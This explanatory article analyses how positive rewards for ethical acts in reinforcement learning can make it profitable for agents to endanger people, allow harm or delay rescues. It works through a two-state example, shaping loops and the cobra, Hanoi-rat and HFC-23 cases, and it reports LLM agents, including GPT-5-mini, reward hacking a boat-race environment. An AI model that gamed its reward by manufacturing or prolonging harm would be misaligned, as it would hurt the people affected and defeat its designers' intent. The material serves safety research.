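# Perverse incentives created by positive bonuses for ethical acts

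## What is a bonus for ethical acts, and how does an agent respond to it?

A perverse incentive is a reward that encourages the outcome its designer wanted to prevent. One can arise in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Designers who want such a program to behave well sometimes add an *ethical bonus*, a positive reward each time it performs an act they class as good, such as rescuing someone or cleaning up a spill. The program can earn these bonuses only when someone is in danger or there is a mess to clean up. If it can cause the danger or the mess itself, doing so may increase its total reward. The result is *manufactured harm*, meaning harm that the program causes because removing it earns a bonus.

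### States, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, the program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′, possibly with some randomness. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. So if "person in danger" is a state, it is the same state whether a storm or the agent endangered the person, unless the designer includes the cause in the state's description.

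Each step also yields a reward, R(s, a, s′), which is a single number. It can be negative, in which case it acts as a penalty. What training tries to maximise is not the next reward but the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours finishing quickly, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no fixed end. One can also read discounting as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the interaction ends. With γ = 0.95 that chance is one in twenty, which gives an expected run of about 20 steps.

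A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, π(s) = a. Its value from a given state, V(s) = E[G], is the average discounted sum of rewards the agent collects by following it from that state. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible value from every starting state.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that an action with a negative reward can still belong to the optimal policy because of what it leads to. This is common and usually desirable, since most useful work requires some sacrifice at first. But it also means that a small penalty on a harmful act may not keep that act out of an optimal policy.

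### Adding something to the task

The *base reward* is the reward that defines the agent's task before the designer adds any ethical term. A *shaping reward* F(s, a, s′) is anything extra that the designer puts on top, so that the agent trains on

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

Designers mostly use shaping to speed up learning. If an agent earns a reward only for winning a football match, it may play for a very long time before it stumbles on a win, and small payments along the way can serve as hints. Murphy uses football to show the risk as well: an agent with an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again, over and over, instead of trying to win. The hint has changed which policy is optimal. (Shaping rewards computed from a potential function, a number assigned to each state, avoid this.)

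An ethical bonus is also a shaping reward, but it is meant to change the agent's final behaviour. In the football case, the ideal hint only helps the agent reach the same final behaviour sooner. A designer adds a bonus for rescues because the base reward alone did not produce them. A safeguard that stops extra rewards from changing the final behaviour therefore suits the football hint, but it would stop the ethical bonus from producing rescues.

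### Bonus, penalty or state cost

There are three main places to attach a number that is supposed to stand for ethics.

An ethical bonus is a reward that the designer gives an agent for a good act. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an early example, called "ethics shaping". The method derives a policy from human data and gives the agent additional reward when this policy identifies its move as ethically relevant. The paper tests the method in three scenarios, including *Driving and Rescuing*, and the trained agents did better than the human policies at positive ethical decisions such as saving people.

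The designer can instead penalize bad acts. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, did this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In one of their set-ups, the agent loses 10 points for killing a harmless creature such as a cow and gets nothing for sparing it. They left out bonuses so that ethics would not become "a competing reward stream to game". *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a design for self-driving cars, includes similar optional penalties: one grows with the number of people an action is likely to injure, and another subtracts 100 if the car deliberately hits a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere.

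The designer can also penalize a bad *state*. A state penalty is a negative reward for every step that the world spends in a harmful condition, whoever caused it. If a person lies injured for ten steps, the total penalty is ten times as large as if the person lies injured for one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also subtracts a penalty at every time step, but only for the agent's own impact on its surroundings. The penalty is set to outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, also scores a condition of the world: it deducts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box stuck in a corner. These deductions go into a separate performance score, not the reward on which the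 agent trains, because the environment tests whether an agent avoids the damage without a specific penalty for it.

If an agent makes only one decision, a bonus of 10 for a rescue and a penalty of 10 for failing to rescue create the same gap between the two options. Over many decisions, the bonus and the penalty are no longer equivalent. The best total an agent can reach with penalties alone is zero, by never doing the bad thing, whereas a bonus raises the total with every further act that qualifies.

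*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research that uses reinforcement learning to produce ethical behaviour. It narrows 605 search results to a few dozen relevant papers and sorts them by the part of the learning system they modify. The most common is the reward function, with 22 papers, followed by the policy, with 8. The reviewed work treats ethics as an extra reward alongside the ordinary ones, as a constraint (where good conduct earns no reward but bad conduct may incur a penalty), or as the benefit of a whole group of agents.

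Their count does not separate bonuses from penalties inside the reward function, so it does not show what share of designs reward good deeds. Other work suggests that penalties are more common than bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes the typical approach as assigning punishments to unsafe or unethical choices. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts an existing safety technique so that the agent minimises penalties for violations rather than maximising rewards for compliance.

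Researchers have since extended the additive method from game worlds to language models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. The training reward is the game's payoff plus 0.5 times a moral term. In one condition, the moral term is based on the model's action. In another, a second language model grades the moral reasoning from 0 to 4, so the bonus rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader.

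### Why designers reach for a bonus

A task reward usually has no term for bystanders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else in it. *Be Considerate* (2021) repeats an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills the other customers because they stand between it and the counter. The goal of fetching coffee includes no penalty for killing them. Singh and colleagues note a milder case in Craftax, where an agent rewarded only for progress will strip a forest bare or kill a harmless creature for a few more points.

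A designer could penalise each harm an agent might cause, but the list of harms has no obvious end. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) gives the example of a factory, where rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy but penalising the many things that could go wrong along the way is hard. A bonus avoids much of this difficulty because it requires only a way of recognising the good act when it happens.

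Duties to help are harder still to write as prohibitions. An agent that drives past an injured person has only carried on with its task, so there is no separate bad act to penalise. To penalise the omission, the designer has to decide in which states help was possible, which actions count as not helping, and how much delay is too much. A rescue, by contrast, is a single event that a program can detect. Moral philosophers also recognise *supererogatory* acts, which are good but not required, such as unusual generosity. Omitting one is not wrong, but a penalty would treat it as wrong, so a bonus seems to be the natural fit.

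Many of the field's test problems are mixed in this way. Vishwanath and colleagues describe a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent should detour to put the rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at somebody else. A designer could penalize throwing it at someone, reward using the bin, or do both. With only the penalty, the agent can still toss the rubbish where it hits no one, so a designer who wants the street clean has a reason to reward using the bin.

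Knoks and Slavkovik find a general line of thought behind bonuses for ethical acts in the recent literature, which treats moral good and evil as further goals that a user may specify and a designer can fold into the overall reward like any others. They call this sensible, though very general, but they worry about what happens to moral reasons when they become rewards. Reasons in ordinary life come in different kinds (a promise is not the same sort of thing as a harm), and philosophers do not usually treat them as numbers that can always be added up. Rewards are such numbers, so if a rescue is worth 10 points, those points can offset any other kind of loss, including a penalty that the designer attached to doing harm.

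### A two-state example

The smallest case that shows the problem has one agent, one person and two states, Safe and Danger. In Safe, the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or endanger the person, for a reward of −2. In Danger, it can rescue the person, for a reward of −1, or leave the person there, for a reward of 0. The designer then adds an ethical bonus of 10 for each rescue. The discount factor is 0.95, and all actions have deterministic outcomes.

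| State | Action | Next state | Base reward | Ethical bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wait | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | Endanger | Danger | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Danger | Rescue | Safe | −1 | +10 | 9 |
| Danger | Leave | Danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer might want the bonus because an agent that optimizes the base reward never helps anyone. It waits in Safe and leaves the person in Danger, because a rescue lowers its reward by 1 and brings nothing in return. This agent never hurts anyone, but the designer wants it to wait in Safe and rescue in Danger.

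With two choices in each of two states, there are four simple policies, and the designer wants only one of them. Another is to endanger the person in Safe and rescue the person in Danger. The optimal policy depends on the size of the bonus, the two costs and the discount factor. In this model, only the agent ever puts a safe person in danger. If the person starts out in Danger, the first rescue is a real service, but the agent must cause the emergency before each later rescue.

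An agent does not need malice, or even a plan, to end up with a harmful policy. Q-learning, one of the standard training methods, shows why. It keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much discounted reward follows from each action in each state, and after every step it nudges the estimate towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0 and that η is 0.1. The agent picks some actions at random, as training methods commonly require, so that it tries every option. Eventually it tries a rescue and receives 9, and its estimate for rescuing rises from 0 to 0.9. The next time a random choice takes the agent from Safe to Danger, the update for "endanger" includes the loss of 2, but also a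 gain of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, because the agent can now perform a rescue. As the estimate for rescuing grows with practice, so does the amount added to the update for "endanger".

Other training methods also strengthen actions that tend to be followed by higher reward. An agent that never happens to try endangering anyone will not learn to do it, so an optimal policy shows the direction in which training pushes agents, though not every agent will end up there. That push depends only on rewards and the states that come next, and in this example neither shows how the person came to be in danger.

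## When does paying for rescues make it profitable to endanger people?

The standard example of an agent that profits from going backwards is a simulated bicycle rider. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used the Sarsa(λ) algorithm to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. The target was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). An untrained program would rarely reach a target that far away by luck, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away.

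The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote the researchers' explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

For example, suppose the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, and its reward is proportional to the ground it gains towards the goal. On each lap it is rewarded for getting about 100 metres closer, then loses nothing for moving 100 metres further away. Ten laps earn as much as the whole trip to the goal, and each further lap earns more. This is a *positive cycle*, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. If the researchers had subtracted as much reward for retreat as they gave for approach, a lap would have earned nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general remedy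 close to this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

A positive cycle may not be an agent's best option. A lap of that circle is about 314 metres long, so circling earns roughly a third as much per metre as riding straight at the goal, but the agent can keep circling for ever. Klassen's example has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Every move costs 1, and reaching the goal brings 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so one step each way leaves a profit of 1. Without discounting, the agent can always take another lap and collect the 100 later. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth for ever is worth about 51, while going directly to the goal from the far end is worth about 103, so the agent does best to finish. At 0.999, going back and forth is worth more, about 501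 against 106.

The problem seen with the bicycle also occurs with modern methods. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave the same kind of one-sided bonus to agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. The agents had to cross a small grid to a goal, through a single opening in a wall or a strip of lava. Each step closer to the goal earned a bonus, and steps away had no penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that any closed loop along which the distance to the goal varies therefore earns a positive total bonus. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and is worth about 2.0 if repeated forever. A direct trip to the goal earns less than 1 in task reward, plus at most 1 in bonuses. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every test.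 Without any bonus, agents on the wall version learned to reach the goal every time.

### From the bicycle to the rescue

Rewarding rescues without penalizing endangerment repeats the flaw in the bicycle's reward, which rewarded riding towards the goal but didn't penalize riding away. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a household example in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create more messes to clean. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) describes a hypothetical robot that earns 1 point per cleaning, so it throws dirt into a room and cleans it again.

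The ethical case is worse than the bicycle case because a bicycle riding away from its goal only wastes time, while the person is in real danger each time the loop repeats.

In the Safe/Danger example, the way back is not quite free. Endangering the person costs the agent 2, and a rescue costs it 1 before the bonus. Whether the cycle pays therefore depends on the size of the bonus, which can now be left open as b. Starting from Safe, the agent loses 2 at once and gains b − 1 a step later. After two steps it is back in Safe with the same prospects as before. If V is the value of repeating this for ever, then

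V = −2 + γ(b − 1) + γ²V

and therefore

V = (γ(b − 1) − 2) / (1 − γ²)

Waiting in Safe forever is worth 0 as long as nobody else causes an accident. The cycle is worth more when γ(b − 1) exceeds 2, which at γ = 0.95 means any bonus above about 3.1. With the designer's bonus of 10, one lap is worth 6.55 and repeating the cycle forever is worth about 67.

The discount factor matters little here. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls to 3, the sum of the two costs. It is slightly higher at 0.95 because the agent incurs the penalty for endangering the person one step before it receives the bonus for the rescue. But if the rescue came 20 steps after the endangerment, the bonus would need to be about 6.6 for one lap to break even.

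### What if accidents happen anyway?

A world where nobody gets into trouble without the agent's help has little use for a rescuer. So suppose that on each step the agent waits in Safe, there is a chance p = 0.05 that an accident puts the person in danger. An honest agent waits, rescues when necessary, and goes back to waiting. The value of this policy from Safe is

V = γp(b − 1) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γp))

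which is about 8 for a bonus of 10. The cycling agent never waits, so accidents do not affect it, and its policy is still worth about 67.

The difference comes from how often each agent rescues someone. The honest agent waits an average of 20 steps for an accident and takes one step to perform the rescue, so it saves someone about once every 21 steps. The cycling agent saves someone every second step, so judging the agents by their number of rescues would rate the harmful one about ten times higher.

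Accidents do raise the threshold a little, because waiting now has some value, which the agent gives up when it causes an emergency itself. Setting the two policies' values against each other shows that endangering pays when

γ(1 − p)(b − 1) > 2(1 + γp)

If the chance of an accident on each waiting step is p = 0.05, endangering people becomes profitable when the bonus exceeds about 3.3. At p = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 7.2. With a bonus of 10, honest conduct is the better policy only if accidents happen on more than 63% of waiting steps. At that rate, the honest agent does as well only because accidents are frequent enough for it to perform a rescue about every 2.6 steps without giving up reward to create the danger.

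### The range of safe bonuses

A bonus below 1 is too small to make up for what the agent loses by rescuing, so the agent leaves the person in danger. In this example, with accidents at 5%, any bonus between 1 and about 3.3, such as 2, makes the agent wait in Safe and rescue in Danger, as the designer wants. A positive bonus for rescues therefore doesn't have to backfire. It did here because the designer's bonus of 10 was too large.

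The margin for error depends on how much reward the agent loses by endangering someone. If it loses c instead of 2, the upper limit becomes 1 + c(1 + γp)/(γ(1 − p)).

| Cost to the agent of endangering the person | Safe bonuses for a rescue |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 to 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 1 to 6.8 |
| 10 | 1 to 12.6 |

When the act of endangering someone loses the agent nothing, the range disappears, because any bonus large enough to make a rescue worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to create the need for one. A loss near zero is plausible, since leaving a gate open takes no more effort than closing it. Cutting a corner may even save the agent time, in which case the base reward already favours creating the danger and the bonus adds to that incentive. To make a bonus of 10 safe in this example, the designer would have to ensure that the act itself loses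 the agent at least 7.8.

These limits come entirely from costs in the base reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that an added reward creates an *interference incentive* if, with the task reward set to zero and only the added reward left, the agent could earn more by departing from its default course of action. With the two costs gone, a bonus of 10 makes the endanger-and-rescue cycle worth about 97, and any bonus above zero makes it worth more than waiting, so a rescue bonus of any size creates an interference incentive. Only wear, fuel, lost time or other costs of endangering people deter the agent, and the designer may have set those numbers for unrelated reasons.

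Real rescues also differ in cost, which can mean that no single bonus motivates every rescue without also making it profitable to endanger people, even when endangering someone always costs the agent something. Suppose that some rescues cost the agent 5, others cost 1, and all earn the same bonus. The bonus has to exceed 5, or the agent will ignore the people who are hard to reach. But any bonus above 3.3 makes it profitable to stage the easy rescues. A bonus that varied with the cost of each rescue might solve this problem, if the designer could measure those costs in advance.

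The upper limit marks the point where cycling becomes the best policy, but agents sometimes settle for a loop that is only better than nothing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in a text version of a boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the boat earns reward on arrow tiles placed around a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and earned about 24 per episode, compared with 9 for the loop. In the rescue example, a bonus between 3.1 and 3.3 creates a similar situation. Cycling earns something, though less than honest rescuing, and a learner that discovers the cycle first could stay in it. A careful designer would keep the bonus below 3.1.

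### Causing, allowing, delaying and seeking

Besides endangering people, an agent can increase its rescue bonuses by standing by while a danger develops, delaying a rescue until the bonus is larger, or looking for people who already need help. These behaviours depend on different features of the environment, so a designer who rules out one may still face the others.

An agent can gain from endangering people only if it has an action that makes danger more likely and a reliable, easy way to undo that danger. It must also be able to earn the bonus more than once for the same rescue, which is why *ELLA* (2021), a method for training agents on tasks with many small steps, caps the bonus for each step per episode.

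A penalty on side effects can also lead an agent to cause harm after a rescue. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a test in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. The agent then puts the vase back on the belt, though it collects the reward only once. It does this because it is also penalized for any difference from what would have happened if it had not acted, and in that case the vase would have broken. Removing the reward would leave this penalty in place.

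Letting harm happen requires only that dangers arise by themselves and that the agent could prevent them. Suppose the agent in Safe has a third option, "guard", which carries no penalty and reduces the chance of an accident from 5% to zero. Always guarding is worth 0 because the agent never performs a rescue, while waiting for accidents and then rescuing is worth about 8. In this example, no bonus above 1 is safe, because the agent then prefers waiting to guarding. Without the bonus, it was indifferent between the two. If each accident also reduces the agent's reward by a, waiting is worthwhile only if γ(b − 1) exceeds a.

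Failing to prevent a danger is probably harder to notice than creating one. A camera can record an agent pushing a swimmer into a pool, but an agent that leaves the pool gate open has only carried on with its work, and the rescue that follows is genuine.

A fixed bonus never makes it profitable to delay a rescue, because a reward loses 5% of its value with each step the agent waits. Delay becomes attractive when the bonus grows with the seriousness of the danger, which a designer might well want so that the agent attends to the worst cases first. Let b₀ be the bonus for rescuing now, bₙ the bonus after n more steps, and V the value of being back in Safe afterwards. Waiting pays when

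γⁿ(bₙ − 1 + γV) > b₀ − 1 + γV

V appears on both sides because a delay also postpones everything the agent would earn after the rescue. With b₀ = 10 and V = 8, the value under honest rescuing, a delay of one step is profitable if the bonus rises to about 10.9. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 10 for helping someone with a minor injury and 50 for saving someone near death, and that an untreated injury takes ten steps to become that serious. Rescuing at once is then worth about 17 to the agent, and waiting is worth about 34. If a death ended the run without a penalty, waiting would still be profitable even if about half of the injured died in the meantime.

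Rewarding each step has a similar effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs and delayed finishing. A medical robot that earns 1 point for each step it spends treating someone stops earning those points when the patient recovers. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an endless stream of these points is worth 20, so the robot does better by finishing only if completing the treatment is worth more than 20, including everything it can earn afterwards. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) reports a mild form of the problem in an agent that navigated using street images. The designers gave early rewards near the goal and restricted them to discourage harvesting, but a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one.

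Seeking out people in need is the one behaviour on the list that a designer may welcome. It requires that people get into trouble beyond the agent's usual route and that the agent can find them. Suppose that patrolling instead of waiting carries a penalty of 0.5 per step but raises the agent's chance of coming across someone in danger from 5% to 20%. With a bonus of 10, patrolling and rescuing is worth about 20, compared with 8 for waiting. More people get help and nobody is worse off, but the agent may neglect the job it was built for or look only where rescues are easy.

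If a patrol costs d per step and finds someone with probability q, it beats waiting when

γ(q − p)(b − 1) > d(1 + γp)

With q = 1 and d = 2, this is exactly the condition for endangering the person, because endangering someone is arithmetically a search that always succeeds and subtracts 2 from the agent's value per attempt. A larger bonus makes the agent search harder, but by the same inequality it also makes endangering people more profitable. When both options are open and the bonus is 10, the agent that could have patrolled for a value of 20 will endanger people for a value of 67. To get patrols without endangerment, the designer has to greatly increase the value the agent loses by endangering people, make endangering them impossible, or find a reward that depends on more than the rescue itself.

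### Why training may not reveal the incentive

All these conditions describe the best policy for a given reward. An agent in training starts far from that policy, and for a while it can look better behaved than it will be in the end.

In the Safe/Danger example with a bonus of 10 and no accidents, the Q-learning agent's estimate for rescuing reaches 1.71 after two rescues. Endangering the person carries a penalty of 2 and leads to a state the agent now values at 0.95 × 1.71, or 1.62, so the agent still expects a loss from each attempt. If the designer stopped training at this point and tested the agent, it would wait in Safe and rescue in Danger, as intended. The third rescue raises the estimate to 2.44, and from then on the agent expects a small gain from each attempt to endanger the person. If those three rescues had followed accidents, the agent would have learned the value of danger solely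 by rescuing a person it had not endangered.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, observed this kind of decline in a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Their agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and it received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Moves left or up had no penalty. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned that it could go back and collect the bonus again. An evaluation that covered only the early episodes would have missed most of the decline.

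The choice of what to measure can also hide the problem. In the lava version of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, agents with the one-sided bonus died in 8% of early training episodes, compared with 23% for agents without any bonus. The agents with the one-sided bonus were safer by that measure, but they were also the group that never learned to reach the goal.

A training simulator may script every emergency and give the agent no means of starting one, so the agent cannot learn to cause harm there. The reward still favours causing harm, and the agent may find a way to do so once it is deployed where its actions can hurt people. The risk is clearest when the agent continues to learn after deployment. An agent with a frozen policy would need to have learned something more general during training, such as steering towards states in which rescues are available.

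Limited ability can make a bonus look safe too. So far, every rescue in the example has succeeded. Suppose instead that each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability σ, that the agent can try again after a failure, and that there are no accidents. Endangering the person then pays when

γ(σb − 1) / (1 − γ(1 − σ)) > 2

An agent that succeeds once in eight rescue attempts profits from endangering people only if the bonus exceeds about 10.8. At a bonus of 10, it still gains by rescuing people it finds in danger, but it would lose by endangering them itself because it would need too many attempts to get them out again. If practice or a better model raises its success rate to one in four, the threshold drops to about 6.4, and the same bonus of 10 makes it profitable to endanger people.

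## Have bounties and credits for good deeds had this effect among people?

Economists speak of a *cobra effect* when a payment intended to reduce a problem makes it worse. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book on mistakes in economic policy. In the anecdote behind the term, a British governor in colonial India offers a bounty for every dead cobra, and people start breeding cobras for the money. When the governor finds out and stops paying, the breeders release their worthless snakes, leaving more cobras than before.

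The anecdote has the same structure as the rescue example. A breeder can raise cobras, which earns nothing, then kill them for the bounty, and repeat this for as long as the bounty lasts. Breeding is profitable if the bounty is worth more than the food, space, time and risk of bites involved in raising a snake.

### Did anyone breed cobras?

Most retellings place the cobra story in Delhi. Heissenberger's *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2013) summarises Siebert's version without naming a city. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the Delhi story apocryphal and says there is little historical evidence for it.

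The earliest known report that people bred cobras for a bounty concerns Madras, in southern India. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, traces the rumour through newspapers and government archives. In 1872 the Madras government began to pay two annas, an eighth of a rupee, for each venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Two months later it halved the bounty and restricted it to cobras. A British newspaper reported the change in September 1873 and mentioned the breeding allegation. The same article cast doubt on it, because Madras had so much uncultivated land that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

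Also in 1873, Dr Edward Nicholson ran a trial in Bangalore, which the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes from official records. He paid 8 annas per cobra, and villagers brought him bags of up to 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, far fewer arrived. Nicholson concluded that no rate would work in Bangalore, because a low reward would make no visible difference to the number of cobras and a high one would lead people to fetch them from far away and keep them "alive until required for the market". He predicted this hoarding but did not report seeing it.

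Officials soon used the rumour to justify policy. In 1877 the Government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards, saying this would encourage people to breed snakes, though it cited no case. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that breeding was highly improbable and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, rejected the idea, arguing that venomous snakes take so long to grow that raising them would never pay.

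Friends of Snakes Society gives Fayrer's view extra weight because he supported bounties. That seems backwards, since a supporter had a motive to dismiss an objection to them. Phipson's letter is better evidence, and it describes a practice that may have started the rumour. People who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched, because they could claim the reward only if the young turned out to be venomous. This is a mild form of delaying a rescue until it earns a reward, though Phipson thought officials should encourage it. The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Somebody may still have bred snakes for the money, but nobody has documented the event that the cobra effect is named after.

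### The rats of Hanoi

A similar story from French colonial Hanoi has better support. The historian Michael Vann documented it in a 2003 article and a later book, which he discusses in Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902, during a worldwide plague pandemic, the city's administration offered one cent for each rat killed. It accepted the severed tail as proof, as Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* also reports. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats into the sewers, where they could breed.

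Hanoi paid catchers for rat tails, and the rats replenished the supply themselves by breeding. This took the catchers almost no effort or expense, whereas a cobra breeder would have had to keep dangerous animals for months. Hanoi is therefore closer to the case where endangering someone takes no effort or expense, and even a small bonus creates a perverse incentive.

Part of the trouble in Hanoi was that the administration paid for tails, which are poor proof that a rat is dead. If it had required whole carcasses, catchers could not have released the rats they were paid for, though they could still have bred others. A tailless rat shows that someone took the tail and let the animal go, but not how many extra rats the bounty produced or whether the city ended up with more rats than it would have had without the scheme.

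### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Carbon markets offer much better data. Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. They usually vent it into the air unless they are required or paid not to. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, they could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne they burned. Each credit allowed its buyer to emit the equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide.

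Factories earned credits for burning HFC-23, a waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22, so they could earn more by producing more of the gas. A factory could make more coolant or let a larger share of its production turn into waste. The second method meant losing some coolant, but at €10 per credit, a price the market exceeded in mid-2011, each tonne of HFC-23 burned earned €117,000. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, point out that the credits could be worth more than the cost of producing the coolant. A factory could then profit from making coolant solely for its waste.

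The clearest evidence comes from four plants at two industrial sites in Russia, which earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and a second waste gas, SF₆. Two of the three projects there began with rules to prevent claims for deliberately produced waste. In June 2011 they dropped these safeguards, retroactively from January 2010. The third project, approved around the same time, never had such safeguards.

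Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the plants' monitoring data with their historical records. At the projects that dropped the safeguards, waste production jumped to record levels in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. At one plant, the rate of SF₆ waste reached 16.9%, compared with a historical 2%, according to Yeo's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (2015). Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of what they earned while no safeguards applied.

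Most of the increase in waste came from a higher waste rate, not higher output, so greater demand for coolant doesn't explain most of it. The increase also began at each plant exactly when extra waste started to earn extra credits. Poor record-keeping is harder to rule out, and some of the extra waste may have been reported but never produced. In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced, and from 2012 one project no longer reported how much it produced.

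The climate damage came from the buyers of the credits, who could emit more carbon dioxide in exchange for a reduction that had not taken place. The extra gas itself was not the source, since the plants burned it.

Factories in developing countries earned credits under a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Most projects could claim credits only up to a limit based on their past output and waste rate, which left some incentive in place. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could claim no credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) describes several plants whose yearly coolant production matched the amount eligible for credits, although it had been lower or more variable before the credits began.

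### Did the gas credits do more harm than good?

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, accept that CDM plants had an incentive to inflate their waste, but argue that critics overlooked the gas plants burned without receiving credits. The limits on credits were strict and stayed fixed while the industry grew, so many plants burned more gas than they were credited for. A plant would accept this because the credits it did receive were so profitable.

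A study of 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 compared the HFC-23 that plants received credits for but would not have emitted without the scheme with the HFC-23 they destroyed without credit. In the middle scenario, these amounts were 5,926 and 5,941 tonnes, so they almost cancelled out. In the least favourable scenario for the same set of rules, the scheme raised net emissions by the equivalent of 7,977 tonnes of HFC-23, and in the most favourable it cut them by 34,000 tonnes.

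The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme. The worst scenario assumes that they would have gradually installed incinerators anyway, although Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the CDM. The best scenario assumes that emissions from existing plants would have nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013. It probably overstates the benefit, because its growth rates come from a forecast for all developing countries that includes new factories. The middle scenario uses an expert's suggestion about how fast a single plant might grow.

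Their broader point holds despite these doubts. A payment can encourage people to manufacture harm and still prevent more harm than it causes, if it also gets them to deal with a large amount of harm that would have occurred anyway. This argument does not justify the Russian projects, which had removed the strict limits it depends on.

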